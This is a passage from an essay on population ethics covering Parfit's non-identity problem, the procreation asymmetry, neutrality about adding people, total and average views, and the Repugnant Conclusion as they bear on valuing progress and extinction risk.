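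Endings fixed by date include the death of the sun, an asteroid strike and a supervolcanic eruption. Endings fixed by stage include a civilisation being weighed down by its own bureaucracy or decadence, using up its resources too early, or destroying itself, for instance in a nuclear war. Ord does not say which kind is more likely. He complains that people who write about the value of progress hardly ever ask this, and that economists often obscure the question by using models in which progress continues for ever.

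Advancing progress can be worthwhile even if humanity's end is much more likely to come at a fixed stage of development than on a fixed date. Suppose humanity's final years would be ten times as good as the present. An advance loses one present year in either case, but if the end has a fixed date, it also gains a final year worth ten present ones. It therefore does good in expectation if the chance of a fixed date is above 10 per cent. Ord considers this a promising way to defend progress. Even then, the gain is small by impersonal standards. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord measures the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time, with no pure time preference. On this measure, an advance with a fixed end date gains the difference between one final year and one present year, however long the future lasts.

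Ord's two kinds of ending leave out the case Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on. Suppose nuclear war is a danger only until people develop a way to prevent it. Advancing progress by a year then removes a year of risk without changing when the future ends if humanity survives. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote and identifies it with state risk, while an end that progress brings closer corresponds to transition risk. If the danger is 0.1 per cent a year, removing one year of it is worth more than one year of the future once that future is longer than about a thousand years.

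Progress might likewise protect people sooner from natural dangers. Ord doubts that this would help much, both because the fossil record suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century and because progress seems to be creating larger risks of its own. From the impersonal standpoint, the low natural risk is a weaker objection than it sounds, because avoiding a risk of 1 in 100,000 for one year would save an expected ten years of a million-year future. The new risks are a stronger objection, since a small increase in man-made risk would cancel that gain.

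Ord also considers speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others, a broader version of Bostrom's differential technological development. He warns that many enthusiasts for progress may not like its implications. If advancing everything is harmful on the whole but advancing some parts is good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. Nuclear weapons and climate change came from scientific, technological and economic progress, so the policy might mean delaying these kinds of progress and speeding up moral and institutional progress.

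## Whether an outcome can be worse though it is worse for no one

When Ord asks what it is worth to move history ahead by a year, he assumes that people in most later years would be better off. But no particular person in the distant future would be better off, because the change would also affect who was alive then. Likewise, a policy that damages the distant future makes nobody living then worse off, since without it they would never have existed. Anyone who judges policies only by their effects on particular people therefore has trouble explaining what is wrong with the damage, which is the main argument for judging policies impersonally.

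### How a policy changes who is born

Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, an abridged chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, infers that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time they did, you would never have existed. Any child they had instead would have been someone else. He allows a month to keep the claim uncontroversial, though even a few seconds' difference would almost certainly have meant a different sperm.

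Large policies affect which couples meet and when they conceive. *Intergenerational Justice* gives the example of Erasmus, the European exchange programme in which more than three million students have taken part since 1987. The European Commission found that over a million babies may owe their existence to it. Those children will have children of their own, so the effect keeps spreading. Parfit thinks it plausible that one or two centuries after a community chooses between two policies, nobody living in it would have existed if it had chosen the other. He asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

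In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* about the person-affecting standpoint, Bostrom argues that any action with a significant effect on the future will very probably change which people come into existence, so it typically doesn't make any future person better or worse off. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, which may become people whichever action we choose.

Small acts can still harm future people in the ordinary way. In one of Parfit's examples, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. If that person had buried the glass, the child would have walked through the wood unhurt. But few decisions about energy or technology affect other people's lives so little.

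### Depletion

Parfit imagines a community that must choose whether to conserve certain resources or use them up. If it chooses Depletion, people live slightly better for two centuries, and then the quality of life is much lower for many centuries than it would have been under Conservation. There are two versions of the case. The numbers here are only illustrative, with 50 as the present quality of life:

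| Policy | Next two centuries | Later centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 50 | 100 |
| Lesser Depletion | 52 | 75 |
| Greater Depletion | 52 | 50 |

It seems obvious that there is something to be said against both kinds of Depletion. But consider this argument:

1. The people who live in the later centuries under Depletion have lives worth living.
2. None of them would have existed under Conservation.
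3. Having a life worth living is not worse for a person than never existing.
4. So Depletion is not worse for any of those people. (It is not worse for anyone in the first two centuries either, since they gain.)
5. What is bad must be bad for someone.
6. So Depletion has no bad effect, and there is no objection to it.

Philosophers disagree about whether causing someone to exist can benefit that person. The third premise does not depend on the answer, because Depletion benefits the later people if existence can be a benefit, and otherwise neither benefits nor harms them.

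Parfit rejects the fifth premise. He thinks that such a large drop in the quality of life must give us some moral reason not to choose Depletion, and he calls the need to explain this reason the non-identity problem. His partial answer is a principle he calls Q. According to Q, if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse, whether or not the same people exist in both.

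One might accept Q and still think that damage matters less if it is worse for nobody. Parfit tests this with two medical programmes. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would give the child a handicap, and treat those who have it. In the second, they test women who plan to conceive, and advise those with a different condition to wait two months until it has gone. Either programme would reduce the number of children with the handicap by 1,000 a year, and the government can afford only one. The first programme cures children who would exist anyway, while the second leads couples to have different children.

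Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile. If the government cancels the first, the children who have the handicap could have been cured, which is not true if it cancels the second. But the children in the first group would be no worse off than those in the second, so they have no stronger claim to help. He calls this the No-Difference View and also applies it to Depletion.

Parfit did not conclude that a world with more people is better, since Q compares only outcomes in which the same number of people live. He thought that a wider theory must cover the other cases, called it Theory X, and admitted that he had not found it. He also did not think that we should wish particular people had never lived. If a girl of 14 has a child and gives him a bad start in life, it would have been better if she had waited and had a different child. But if she loves her child, it is not irrational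 for her to be glad that she had him.

### Climate change and the pace of technology

Parfit (2017) applies the argument to climate change in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. In his example, a community chooses a cheaper energy policy that adds to global warming. Several centuries later, floods, droughts and heatwaves kill many people and make life much worse for many others. The policy is not worse for any of these people, even those who die, because without it they would never have lived. Parfit still thinks the policy clearly does something to make things worse.

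The argument weakens appeals to future generations on both sides of the debate about technology. Suppose that a hurried transition to advanced AI leaves the world with a permanently worse form of government, like the authoritarian world government that MacAskill and Assadi imagine. If everyone's life is still worth living, then after the first century or two this outcome is worse for almost nobody. The same problem affects the case for faster progress to make people in 2300 rich, because different people would exist in 2300 if progress were slower. A strict person-affecting standpoint leaves both sides to argue about people alive now and in the next few generations.

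If medicine let people now alive live for another thousand years, some of them would still be around to suffer from bad decisions made today, so depleting resources would be worse for someone.

According to *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*, Parfit wrote in 1983 that he was tempted to suppress his argument because he did not want anyone to conclude that we can care less about the remote effects of our policies.

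### Accepting that nobody acts wrongly

David Boonin accepts much of the conclusion that Parfit wants to avoid. In his main example, a woman called Wilma can conceive now and have a blind child, or take a pill every day for two months and then conceive a different child who can see. She doesn't take the pills, and has a blind daughter, Pebbles, whose life is worth living. Gardner sets out Boonin's argument in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, a review of his 2014 book of the same name. An act harms people only if it makes them worse off, and Wilma has not made Pebbles worse off or harmed anyone else. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody, and an act that wrongs nobody isn't wrong, so Wilma's choice isn't wrong. Boonin calls this the "Implausible Conclusion" and accepts it because he thinks every way of avoiding it fails. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin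 (2019) defends it against six critics.

He also tries to make it less implausible. We are used to cases where a person is badly off because someone made them worse off, and he thinks we carry our reaction over to cases where nobody did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* objects that people who have the distinction clearly in mind still think Depletion is wrong. Boonin also compares Wilma to someone who could save a distant child's life with a fairly small donation and doesn't. Many people think donating would be better but refusing isn't wrong.

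Parfit replies that this comparison changes the subject to how much morality can demand. If the better act would require no sacrifice from anyone, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw, it seems wrong to choose an act that makes things go much worse, even if it is worse for nobody. This is convincing, but real policies rarely fit the description, because conserving resources or delaying a technology requires some sacrifice from the living. Boonin could say that they are free to refuse it. He finds this hardest to believe when a society chooses cheap energy whose toxic waste will kill tens of thousands of people in five hundred years, and he calls the claim that this choice is not wrong the "Even More Implausible Conclusion".

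In *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, Risberg argues that Boonin's reasoning permits more than Boonin intends. If we may create someone with a poor but worthwhile life instead of someone with a good one, the same argument implies that we may create someone whose life is not worth living instead.

Gardner points out that an act can be permissible even if there is a reason against it. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a drowning child, but the promise was still a reason to go. Similarly, Wilma might have a reason to wait even if she does nothing wrong by conceiving now. This matters more for governments than for parents, because a government comparing two energy policies wants to know what counts for and against each, and not just which ones it may adopt. According to Parfit, Boonin also accepts that acts like Wilma's can make the outcome much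 worse, so his view doesn't support the claim that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for nobody.

### Harm below a threshold

Other philosophers keep the idea that a wrong needs a victim, but deny that harming people requires making them worse off. In Seana Shiffrin's example, someone drops a gold bar on your head as a gift, and the blow harms you even if you are better off overall. Elizabeth Harman similarly holds that an act harms people if it causes them pain, disability or early death, whatever benefits it also brings. On a threshold view, an act harms people if it causes them to live below a certain quality of life, even if they could not have lived any better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* favours combining the threshold with the usual test, so that a policy harms people if it leaves them below the threshold or makes them worse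 off than they would have been.

In his main objection, Parfit compares two women. Any child Sarah has will die of a disease at 40, after a life well worth living. Clare would have such a child if she conceived now, but if she waited two months, she would have a different child who would live to 80. Most people think that Sarah may have a child and that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So if Clare acts wrongly, the reason must be what she could have done for the other child.

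There is a fairly good answer to this. Both women may harm their child, but Sarah, unlike Clare, has a justification, because this is her only chance to be a parent. Gardner similarly says that there is a reason against choosing to conceive a blind child, but that it may be outweighed if the alternative is to have no child. A government that could easily choose a safer policy would be in Clare's position.

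The threshold view has more trouble with Depletion itself. The later people live much better than we do under Lesser Depletion, and about as well as we do under Greater Depletion. Unless our lives are below the threshold, neither policy causes anyone to fall below it. A lower threshold makes it easier to explain why we shouldn't leave people in misery, but harder to explain why we shouldn't permanently give up a much better world.

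*David Boonin on the Non-Identity Argument* (Gardner 2019) tests whether blindness harms Pebbles by comparing her life with one in which she exists and can see, whether or not Wilma could have given her that life. Boonin replies that this may show that Wilma harms Pebbles, but not that she wrongs her. If Wilma had blinded a sighted daughter, the daughter could reasonably resent it and wish her mother had not done it. Pebbles can't so easily wish that Wilma had waited, since Pebbles would then never have existed.

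### Rights that a worthwhile life does not cancel

People can sometimes complain about an act that was good for them. James Woodward discusses an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes and kills everyone. The refusal saves the man's life, but it still violates his right not to suffer discrimination. Gregory Kavka gives a harder case, in which a couple sign a contract to have a child and sell it into slavery for $50,000. The child has a life worth living and would not have existed without the contract, but it seems clear that the couple have violated its rights.

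Future people could have rights of this kind. *Intergenerational Justice* argues that it is enough that they will have rights when they live and that our actions can violate those rights. They need not have any rights now, or a right to exist. If our waste poisons someone in five hundred years, she can object that she had a right not to be killed.

Parfit doubts that rights can fully explain the objection to choices that are worse for no one. He recalls a man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when he was born, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive. If someone told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could say that he waived that right. Others answer that a person can be glad to exist without giving up a right. Parfit concedes that not everyone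 would waive their rights, so that rights may provide some objection to Greater Depletion. It would likewise be rash for a government to assume that everyone killed by its waste would have waived their rights.

Appealing to rights may also imply that too many acts are wrong. If it is wrong to create a child who will be a slave, it seems wrong for an enslaved couple to have children. One response is that a couple who sell their child into slavery exploit the child for gain, while the enslaved couple do not. That response doesn't cover a society that damages the future through carelessness and gains nothing.

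Lesser Depletion is again the hardest case. The people who live later are richer than we are, and on most theories of rights they have no claim to be richer still. Parfit thinks that our reason to leave them even better off comes from beneficence, the part of morality concerned with doing good, and that the non-identity problem shows we must revise this part.

### Comparing whoever fills a role

We can naturally say that Wilma's choice was worse for "her child", and this can be true if the phrase means whichever child she has, rather than Pebbles. Parfit thought this was a trick of language. Similarly, a general can make sure "his side" always wins by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, but only winning battles shows military skill.

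Caspar Hare gives a better reason to take such phrases seriously. In his example, Tess is an official in charge of car safety. Her new rules make accidents less severe, but they also change how people drive, so Jill has a minor accident where Jack would have had a serious one. The rules are worse for Jill but still good, because Tess's duty is to accident victims, whoever they turn out to be. Hare argues that Wilma has the same sort of duty to her child.

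Boonin objects that Tess's duty is to limit the harm that accident victims suffer, not to make them as well off as possible. If it were the latter, she should steer accidents towards healthier people, who would be in better shape afterwards even if their injuries were worse. He also argues that Tess has her duty because she agreed to do the job, whereas Wilma agreed to nothing. If the role alone created the duty, a doctor opening a new practice should choose the healthiest people as patients.

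The second objection is weaker against governments, since ministers do agree to look after a population whose members change, but the first still applies. If a government owes future citizens only protection from harm, it may choose Lesser Depletion. If it owes them the best possible lives, whoever they are, it could fulfil that duty by admitting only healthy and prosperous immigrants.

Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, rejects the premise that the children are different people. He argues that we should understand identity more loosely, so that the same child could be born either impaired or healthy. In response to a related proposal, Boonin argues that most people who condemn Wilma's choice would still condemn it if they were sure the other child would have been someone else. A looser idea of identity is also hard to apply to large policies, because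 after two centuries there is no obvious way to match the people in one possible population with those in another.

### Parfit's later view

In his unfinished 2017 paper, Parfit called it a "bad mistake" to have relied on impersonal principles such as Q. He now wanted to explain why Depletion is bad in terms of what is good for people. He argued that being caused to exist is good for someone whose life is worth living, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On what he called the Wide Principle, one outcome can therefore be worse than another by being less good for its people than the other would have been for its own. For example, the 40 good years Clare's child gets are less good for that child than 80 would have been for the child she could have had.

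This changes Parfit's explanation more than his conclusion. The Wide Principle still counts what merely possible people would have gained, and still implies that an outcome can be worse though it is worse for no one. In that sense, Parfit continued to accept impersonal value.

He also used the paper to criticise what he called the Two-Tier View, on which we have a reason to avoid damage like Depletion, but a weaker one than if it were worse for particular people. Many people find this a sensible compromise. Parfit's objection is that it can rank outcomes in a circle. Consider three people and how long each would live:

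| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 years | 80 years | never exists |
| B | 80 years | never exists | 60 years |
| C | never exists | 60 years | 80 years |

Tom lives 20 years longer in B than in A. B also replaces Dick's 80 years with Harry's 60, but that loss has less weight on the Two-Tier View, so B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B because Harry lives 20 years longer, and A is better than C because Dick does. On the Wide Principle, the three outcomes are equally good, since each contains one life of 60 years and one of 80.

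A defender could treat the Two-Tier View as a claim about what we ought to do rather than about which outcome is better, and Parfit finds this fairly plausible. If Jack is about to die at 70, perhaps we ought to give him another year rather than ensure that the next person to be born lives for 80 years instead of 60. We would then be making the outcome worse, as we might by saving our own child instead of several strangers. Someone could defend faster medical progress in the same way, by arguing that the living have a special claim on us. Parfit warns that if every generation reasons like this, together they may "wreck the Earth".

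### What this means for extinction

Parfit's 2017 paper opens with a case in which we discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die, though nobody is worse off.

Most of the replies give no reason to object to extinction unless it cuts short or spoils the lives of people who do exist. A threshold for harm protects only people who exist, and extinction ensures that nobody will ever fall below it. If avoiding such harm were all that mattered, that would even count in favour of extinction. Future people's rights give them no claim to be created, and a duty to future citizens, whoever they turn out to be, applies to no one if there are none. These replies can explain, without appealing to impersonal value, why a policy that leaves people in 2500 sick or enslaved is wrong, but not why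 it would be wrong to leave the world empty.

Q doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies only to outcomes with equal numbers of people. Someone can therefore accept everything Parfit says about Depletion, and give full weight to the quality of life in distant centuries, without agreeing that a 1 per cent risk of extinction puts 80 trillion expected life-years at stake. Of the principles discussed here, only the Wide Principle gives a reason to prevent extinction for the sake of people who would otherwise never live, because on that principle existence can benefit them.

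## Whether it is good to add happy people

The case for treating extinction as an enormous loss assumes that an extra happy life makes the world better. Many people who agree with Parfit about Depletion reject that assumption. They think any future people should have good lives, but that nobody loses anything if there are none.

### Making people happy or making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave this position its slogan in 1973, when he wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". He had already argued for it in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), where he defended utilitarianism against the charge that it obliges us to have as many happy children as we can. He argued that every duty must be owed on account of some person whose happiness depends on what we do. If we set aside the parents and everyone else the child might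 affect, nobody becomes happier when a happy child is born. The child is not happier than before, because he did not exist before.

Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that his subjects' happiness is about to rise. A city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country and raise its average happiness. No Fervian who hears the announcement will be better off, and Narveson thinks the king has cheated by changing who counts as a Fervian. In his view, people who say that the birth of a happy person increases the general happiness make the same mistake.

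The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart admitted that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of one million equally happy beings. Narveson replied that this is a matter of taste. He argued that we ought to keep our promises but need not make as many as possible in order to keep them, and that we likewise need not create people in order to do them good.

He was not neutral about creating miserable people. People who have no child do not break a duty to make their child happy, because there is no child they have failed. But if they have a child they know will suffer all his life, they have inflicted suffering on someone.

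The comparison with promises shows that the position is coherent, but it does little to persuade someone who starts from the opposite view. A kept promise has no obvious value apart from the promise itself, whereas a happy life seems valuable to the person living it. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule* that creating someone with a wonderful life does something hugely worthwhile for that person. Parfit came to a similar view in his last paper. Narveson would reply that this again compares the child's happiness with nothing.

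### The asymmetry

Philosophers call Narveson's combination of views the procreation asymmetry. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, states it for a choice between creating nobody and creating some additional people, when the choice does not affect anyone else. We ought not to create the additional people if their lives would certainly be bad, and we may create them but do not have to if their lives would certainly be good. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends the similar claim that we have a strong reason not to create a life if we can foresee that it would be bad for the person living it, but no reason to create a life just because it would be good.

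The usual reason given for the asymmetry is that a wrong needs a victim. Someone we bring into a wretched life can complain about it, but if we decline to create someone who would have flourished, nobody exists to complain.

Thomas illustrates the stakes by comparing a future containing 10²⁰ flourishing lives with one in which humanity dies out. If the asymmetry is true, choosing extinction is permissible, at least if it affects nobody already alive. But on the total view, moving a one-in-a-billion chance from extinction to the populated future is worth 10¹¹ lives, more than ten times the number of people alive today.

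### Counting only some people

We can build a theory around the asymmetry by counting only some of the people who might live. Greaves distinguishes three versions in *Population axiology*. Presentism counts people who exist now. Actualism counts everyone who ever lives, including future people. Necessitarianism counts people who will exist whichever option we choose. Bostrom's 2014 definition of the person-affecting standpoint is necessitarian, and the simpler version in his 2026 paper is close to presentism.

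All three versions imply that there is no reason to have a child for the child's own sake. They face problems when the people they leave out have much at stake.

Suppose we can give the people of 2300 either blissful lives or hellish ones. None of them exists yet, so a presentist has to call the two futures equally good. Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of presentism. An actualist avoids this result, but their ranking of two policies can depend on which one we choose. Suppose one policy leads to a population with a wellbeing of 100 and another leads to different people with a wellbeing of 20. If we choose the second policy, the people at 20 are actual and the people at 100 are merely possible, so the actualist has to call the second policy better even though it is worse. Had we chosen the first policy, the actualist would have to call that one better.

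For necessitarianism, the difficulty is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Xavier exists whatever we do, while Yasmin exists only in the first two options:

| Option | Xavier | Yasmin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 90 |
| Second | 51 | 10 |
| Third | 50 | never exists |

If only the first two options are available, both people count and the first is far better. If the third is also available, Yasmin's existence depends on our choice, so only Xavier counts and the second option is best. Yasmin loses 80 so that Xavier can gain 1, merely because we could have chosen not to create her. Similarly, if a government's options include a policy that would end the human race, the interests of every later generation don't count when the options are compared.

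Another proposal is that we can never compare outcomes that contain different people. Greaves objects that this is much too strong, because adding one person plainly makes things worse if it turns everyone else's life from bliss into hell.

### Broome's argument against neutrality

The economist and philosopher John Broome finds neutrality, the view that adding people is neither good nor bad in itself, attractive and thinks it shapes much public policy. In *Should We Value Population?* (Broome, 2005), he points out that making roads safer saves people who go on to have children and grandchildren. The total wellbeing of these descendants will usually be far greater than that of the people saved. Yet economists who put a value on road safety leave the descendants out, which Broome thinks makes sense only if neutrality is true.

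He argues that this cannot be true over any range of wellbeing. Consider three outcomes in which everyone else is exactly as well off:

| Outcome | The extra person |
|---|---|
| A | never exists |
| B | exists with a wellbeing of 5 |
| C | exists with a wellbeing of 8 |

If neutrality means that adding her leaves the world exactly as good as before, A is exactly as good as B and as C, so B and C are equally good. But C is better than B, since it is better for her and the same for everyone else. At most one level of wellbeing can therefore be neutral in this sense.

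A defender of neutrality can answer that "neither better nor worse" does not mean "equally good". Sartre described a student who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French forces. Perhaps neither choice was better, but they were not equally good either, because the values were too different to weigh precisely. If A is related to B and C in this way, we cannot infer from this how B compares with C.

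Broome replies with a second example:

| Outcome | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 |

B only adds the woman, so by neutrality it is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the woman gains more than the man loses and the worse-off person does better. So C cannot be worse than A either. But C differs from A only in that the man loses 20 and the woman exists. If her existence is neutral, a bad change and a neutral change together produce a result that is not bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it cancels out the harm to the man.

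Greedy neutrality does not justify ignoring changes in population. Broome expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people and also to change how many people are ever born, though he would not predict whether that number would rise or fall. If the change in numbers is neutral in the greedy sense, it could cancel the badness of the deaths, and we could no longer say that global warming is bad. The problem is just as serious for a policy on advanced technology, which would surely change the size of later generations too. Broome concludes that we have to give up neutrality as a claim about goodness, even though we do not yet know how to value population. He leaves open that neutrality may be right as a claim about duty. A couple may do nothing wrong by deciding not to have a child, even if having one would make the world better.

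### What is left of neutrality

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends the view that outcomes with and without an extra person are incommensurable, because people can permissibly prefer either one. He does not consider the view's greediness unacceptable. The view fits the table above reasonably well, since one person might prefer A for the man's sake and another might prefer C for the woman's. It is less helpful to a government, because the larger the change in population, the more often it leaves the government's options unranked.

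Thomas takes the route that Broome left open and treats the asymmetry as a principle about what we ought to choose. He accepts that it leads to choices that go round in a circle:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | never exists | never exists |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

Adam exists in outcomes 1, 2 and 3, but Eve and Cain exist only in 2 and 3. We ought to choose 2 over 1 because it benefits Adam and the new lives are good. We ought to choose 3 over 2 because the same people exist and are better off on average. Yet we may choose 1 over 3, because Adam does better in 1 and we are not obliged to create Eve and Cain. These judgments would be incoherent if "ought to choose" meant "is better". Thomas agrees that it cannot mean that, and he suggests that the value of an outcome may well follow total welfare. On this view, a future with 10²⁰ good lives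 could be much better than extinction without anyone being required to bring it about.

It is hard to turn the asymmetry into a full theory. The simplest attempt is to minimise complaints, where a person's complaint is the amount by which she could have been better off, counting non-existence as zero. Suppose we can create Eve and Cain with lives at 10 and Abel with a life at −1. Only Abel would have a complaint, so this theory forbids creating the three of them. Any long future will contain people like Abel, so the theory favours extinction. One natural way of extending it to uncertain choices would even forbid having a child who will almost certainly be very happy but whose life will be slightly bad if a tossed coin lands on its edge.

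Thomas avoids these results with a distinction he takes from Joshua Gert, between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that merely justify doing it. Eve's and Cain's good lives can justify creating the group despite Abel, but they cannot require us to create it. If good lives can justify creating Abel, they might also justify making existing people slightly worse off. Thomas leaves this question open, and calls a version of the asymmetry "soft" if it allows this and "hard" if it does not.

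In a talk based on the paper, he works out the hard version for risky choices. When we compare two policies, we first add up the effects on people who will exist under both. Next we compare the wellbeing of the people who will exist under only one policy, up to the number that the two policies have in common. If one policy leads to more people, the surplus people count only if their lives would be bad. When outcomes are uncertain, we use expected numbers and expected wellbeing.

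Suppose a slow policy leads to an expected 990 billion future people and a fast one to 980 billion, because the fast policy carries more risk of extinction. If average wellbeing is 50 either way, Thomas's rule gives the extra 10 billion good lives no weight, so the choice depends on the interests of people alive now. But if the slow policy would also raise the average to 51, that gain counts in full for 980 billion people and will probably outweigh anything at stake for people alive now. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can therefore be almost indifferent to extinction risk, apart from its effect on people alive now, while caring a great deal about how good the distant future is.

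### Three ways to rank the same futures

People who reject neutrality still have to decide how much an added life is worth. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of people who ever live, *w* is their average wellbeing, and zero is the point above which a life is worth living.

- Total view: value = *n* × *w*
- Average view: value = *w*
- Critical-level view: value = *n* × (*w* − α)

The critical level, α, is the level of wellbeing above which an extra person's existence improves the world. If α is 10, adding someone with a wellbeing of 3 makes the outcome slightly worse, even though her life is worth living.

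Here are three possible histories of humanity:

| History | People who ever live | Average wellbeing | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 billion | 60 | 6 trillion | 60 | 5 trillion |
| Long | 1 trillion | 50 | 50 trillion | 50 | 40 trillion |
| Crowded | 100 trillion | 3 | 300 trillion | 3 | −700 trillion |

The total view ranks the crowded history first, the average view the short one, and the critical-level view the long one. All three are impersonal, since their rankings don't depend on who the people are.

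On the total view, extinction is bad in proportion to the number of people who would have lived, as long as their lives would have been good on average. The same is true on the critical-level view if their welfare would have averaged more than the critical level, α, but each life counts for less. If it would have averaged less than α, extinction is the better outcome on this view, even if everyone would have been glad to live.

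On the average view, extinction is bad only if later people would have been better off than the average person before them. Perhaps they would have been. If the first 100 billion people have an average welfare of 20 and later people average 50, the next 900 billion raise the all-time average from 20 to 47. But the 9 trillion after them raise it only to 49.7. So an averager may want humanity to last for a long time but has little reason to care whether it lasts ten times longer. The enormous stakes in *Astronomical Waste* depend on a view much closer to the total view.

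The average view also implies that adding a person in agony can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and hardly anyone accepts it. If a hundred people are at 100, adding one person in agony at −50 lowers the average to 98.5, while adding ten people with excellent lives at 80 lowers it to 98.2. The critical-level view has the same implication. With α at 10, adding one person at −50 subtracts 60 from the value of the world, while adding ten people at 3 subtracts 70.

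A critical range is meant to combine the critical-level view with neutrality. As *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* defines it, one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every critical level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 10, the long history is better than the short one, but the crowded history and the short one are incommensurable because their ranking reverses as α rises. This view keeps Broome's greedy neutrality, but only for lives within the range.

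### The Repugnant Conclusion

The crowded history illustrates the best-known objection to the total view. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of 2 trillion, so the total view ranks them higher, although their lives are barely worth living. The total view implies that, however good the first population is, some larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

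Avoiding it is surprisingly hard. Start again with ten billion people at 100, and take two steps:

1. Raise all ten billion to 101, and add 990 billion people at 1, whose lives are worth living and who harm nobody. This seems to be an improvement.
2. Bring everyone to the same level, 3. The total rises from 2 trillion to 3 trillion, and inequality disappears. This also seems to be an improvement.

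If both steps are improvements and "better than" is transitive, a population of a trillion people at level 3 is better than one of ten billion at level 100. With larger populations, the final level can be as close to zero as we like. So we must accept the Repugnant Conclusion, reject one of the steps, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

The most obvious response is to reject the first step by denying that adding the extra people leaves the world no worse. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that limit this response. Each shows that no population axiology can satisfy every condition on a list of conditions that seem hard to deny. Greaves notes that some of the theorems replace the condition about adding good lives with one that rules out the Sadistic Conclusion, and the contradiction remains. Arrhenius also proved versions about what we ought to choose,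 so someone who refuses to talk about better and worse outcomes faces much the same problem.

Theodore Sider devised a formula that shows how such trade-offs arise. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and never counts merely adding good lives as a change for the worse, because it gives the most weight to the best-off person, less to the next, and so on. If Jim is at 100 and Bob is at 20, bringing both to 60 makes things worse under this formula. Sider did not believe the formula and offered it only to show that the combination was possible.

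The theorems show that no axiology can keep all of these intuitions, but they don't show which one to give up. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives avoids all of the existing theorems, and the total view satisfies all their other conditions, which is a strong point in its favour. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, suggests instead that it may be vague which outcomes are better, and that this could at least soften the theorems.

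In the 2021 joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, 29 researchers, including Zuber and Venkatesh, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, that the difficulty the conclusion raises is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties may prove decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable.

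They disagree about the reasons. Some distrust the intuition because people cannot grasp very large numbers, may picture themselves among the well-off population, and may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Others point out that the conclusion concerns populations of unlimited size, so theories that differ on it may have the same implications for every choice we actually face. The statement also records that Parfit changed his mind late in life and called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

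The signatories include Greaves, Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead, who have all argued for giving great weight to the long-term future, so they are not a representative sample of the profession. But the statement's main claim is modest and, given the theorems, hard to reject. If every theory has some implication that looks terrible, one such implication cannot be enough to rule a theory out.

### Peace, a terrible war and the end of humanity

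Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

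If 8 billion people are alive, a war that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. If only the deaths matter, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. But if the survivors of the smaller war would rebuild and humanity would then continue at its present size for a million years, the larger war also prevents 8,000 trillion years of life. The smaller war takes about 317 billion years of life, at 40 years for each person killed. On the total view, the difference between the two wars is then about 25,000 times the difference between peace and the smaller war.

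The result depends on whether the survivors would recover. If they had only a 10% chance of rebuilding, the smaller war would destroy nine-tenths of humanity's expected future, and the first difference would be about nine times the second. Assuming that peace would have secured the long future, Parfit's ranking holds only if the chance of recovery is above about 50%.

People can agree with Parfit about the two wars without accepting the total view. He thought utilitarians would agree because they would regret the lost happiness, but so would people who care most about science, art and moral progress, which have had only a few thousand years to develop. Surveys are needed to find out how members of the public answer, and why.

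### When survival would be worse

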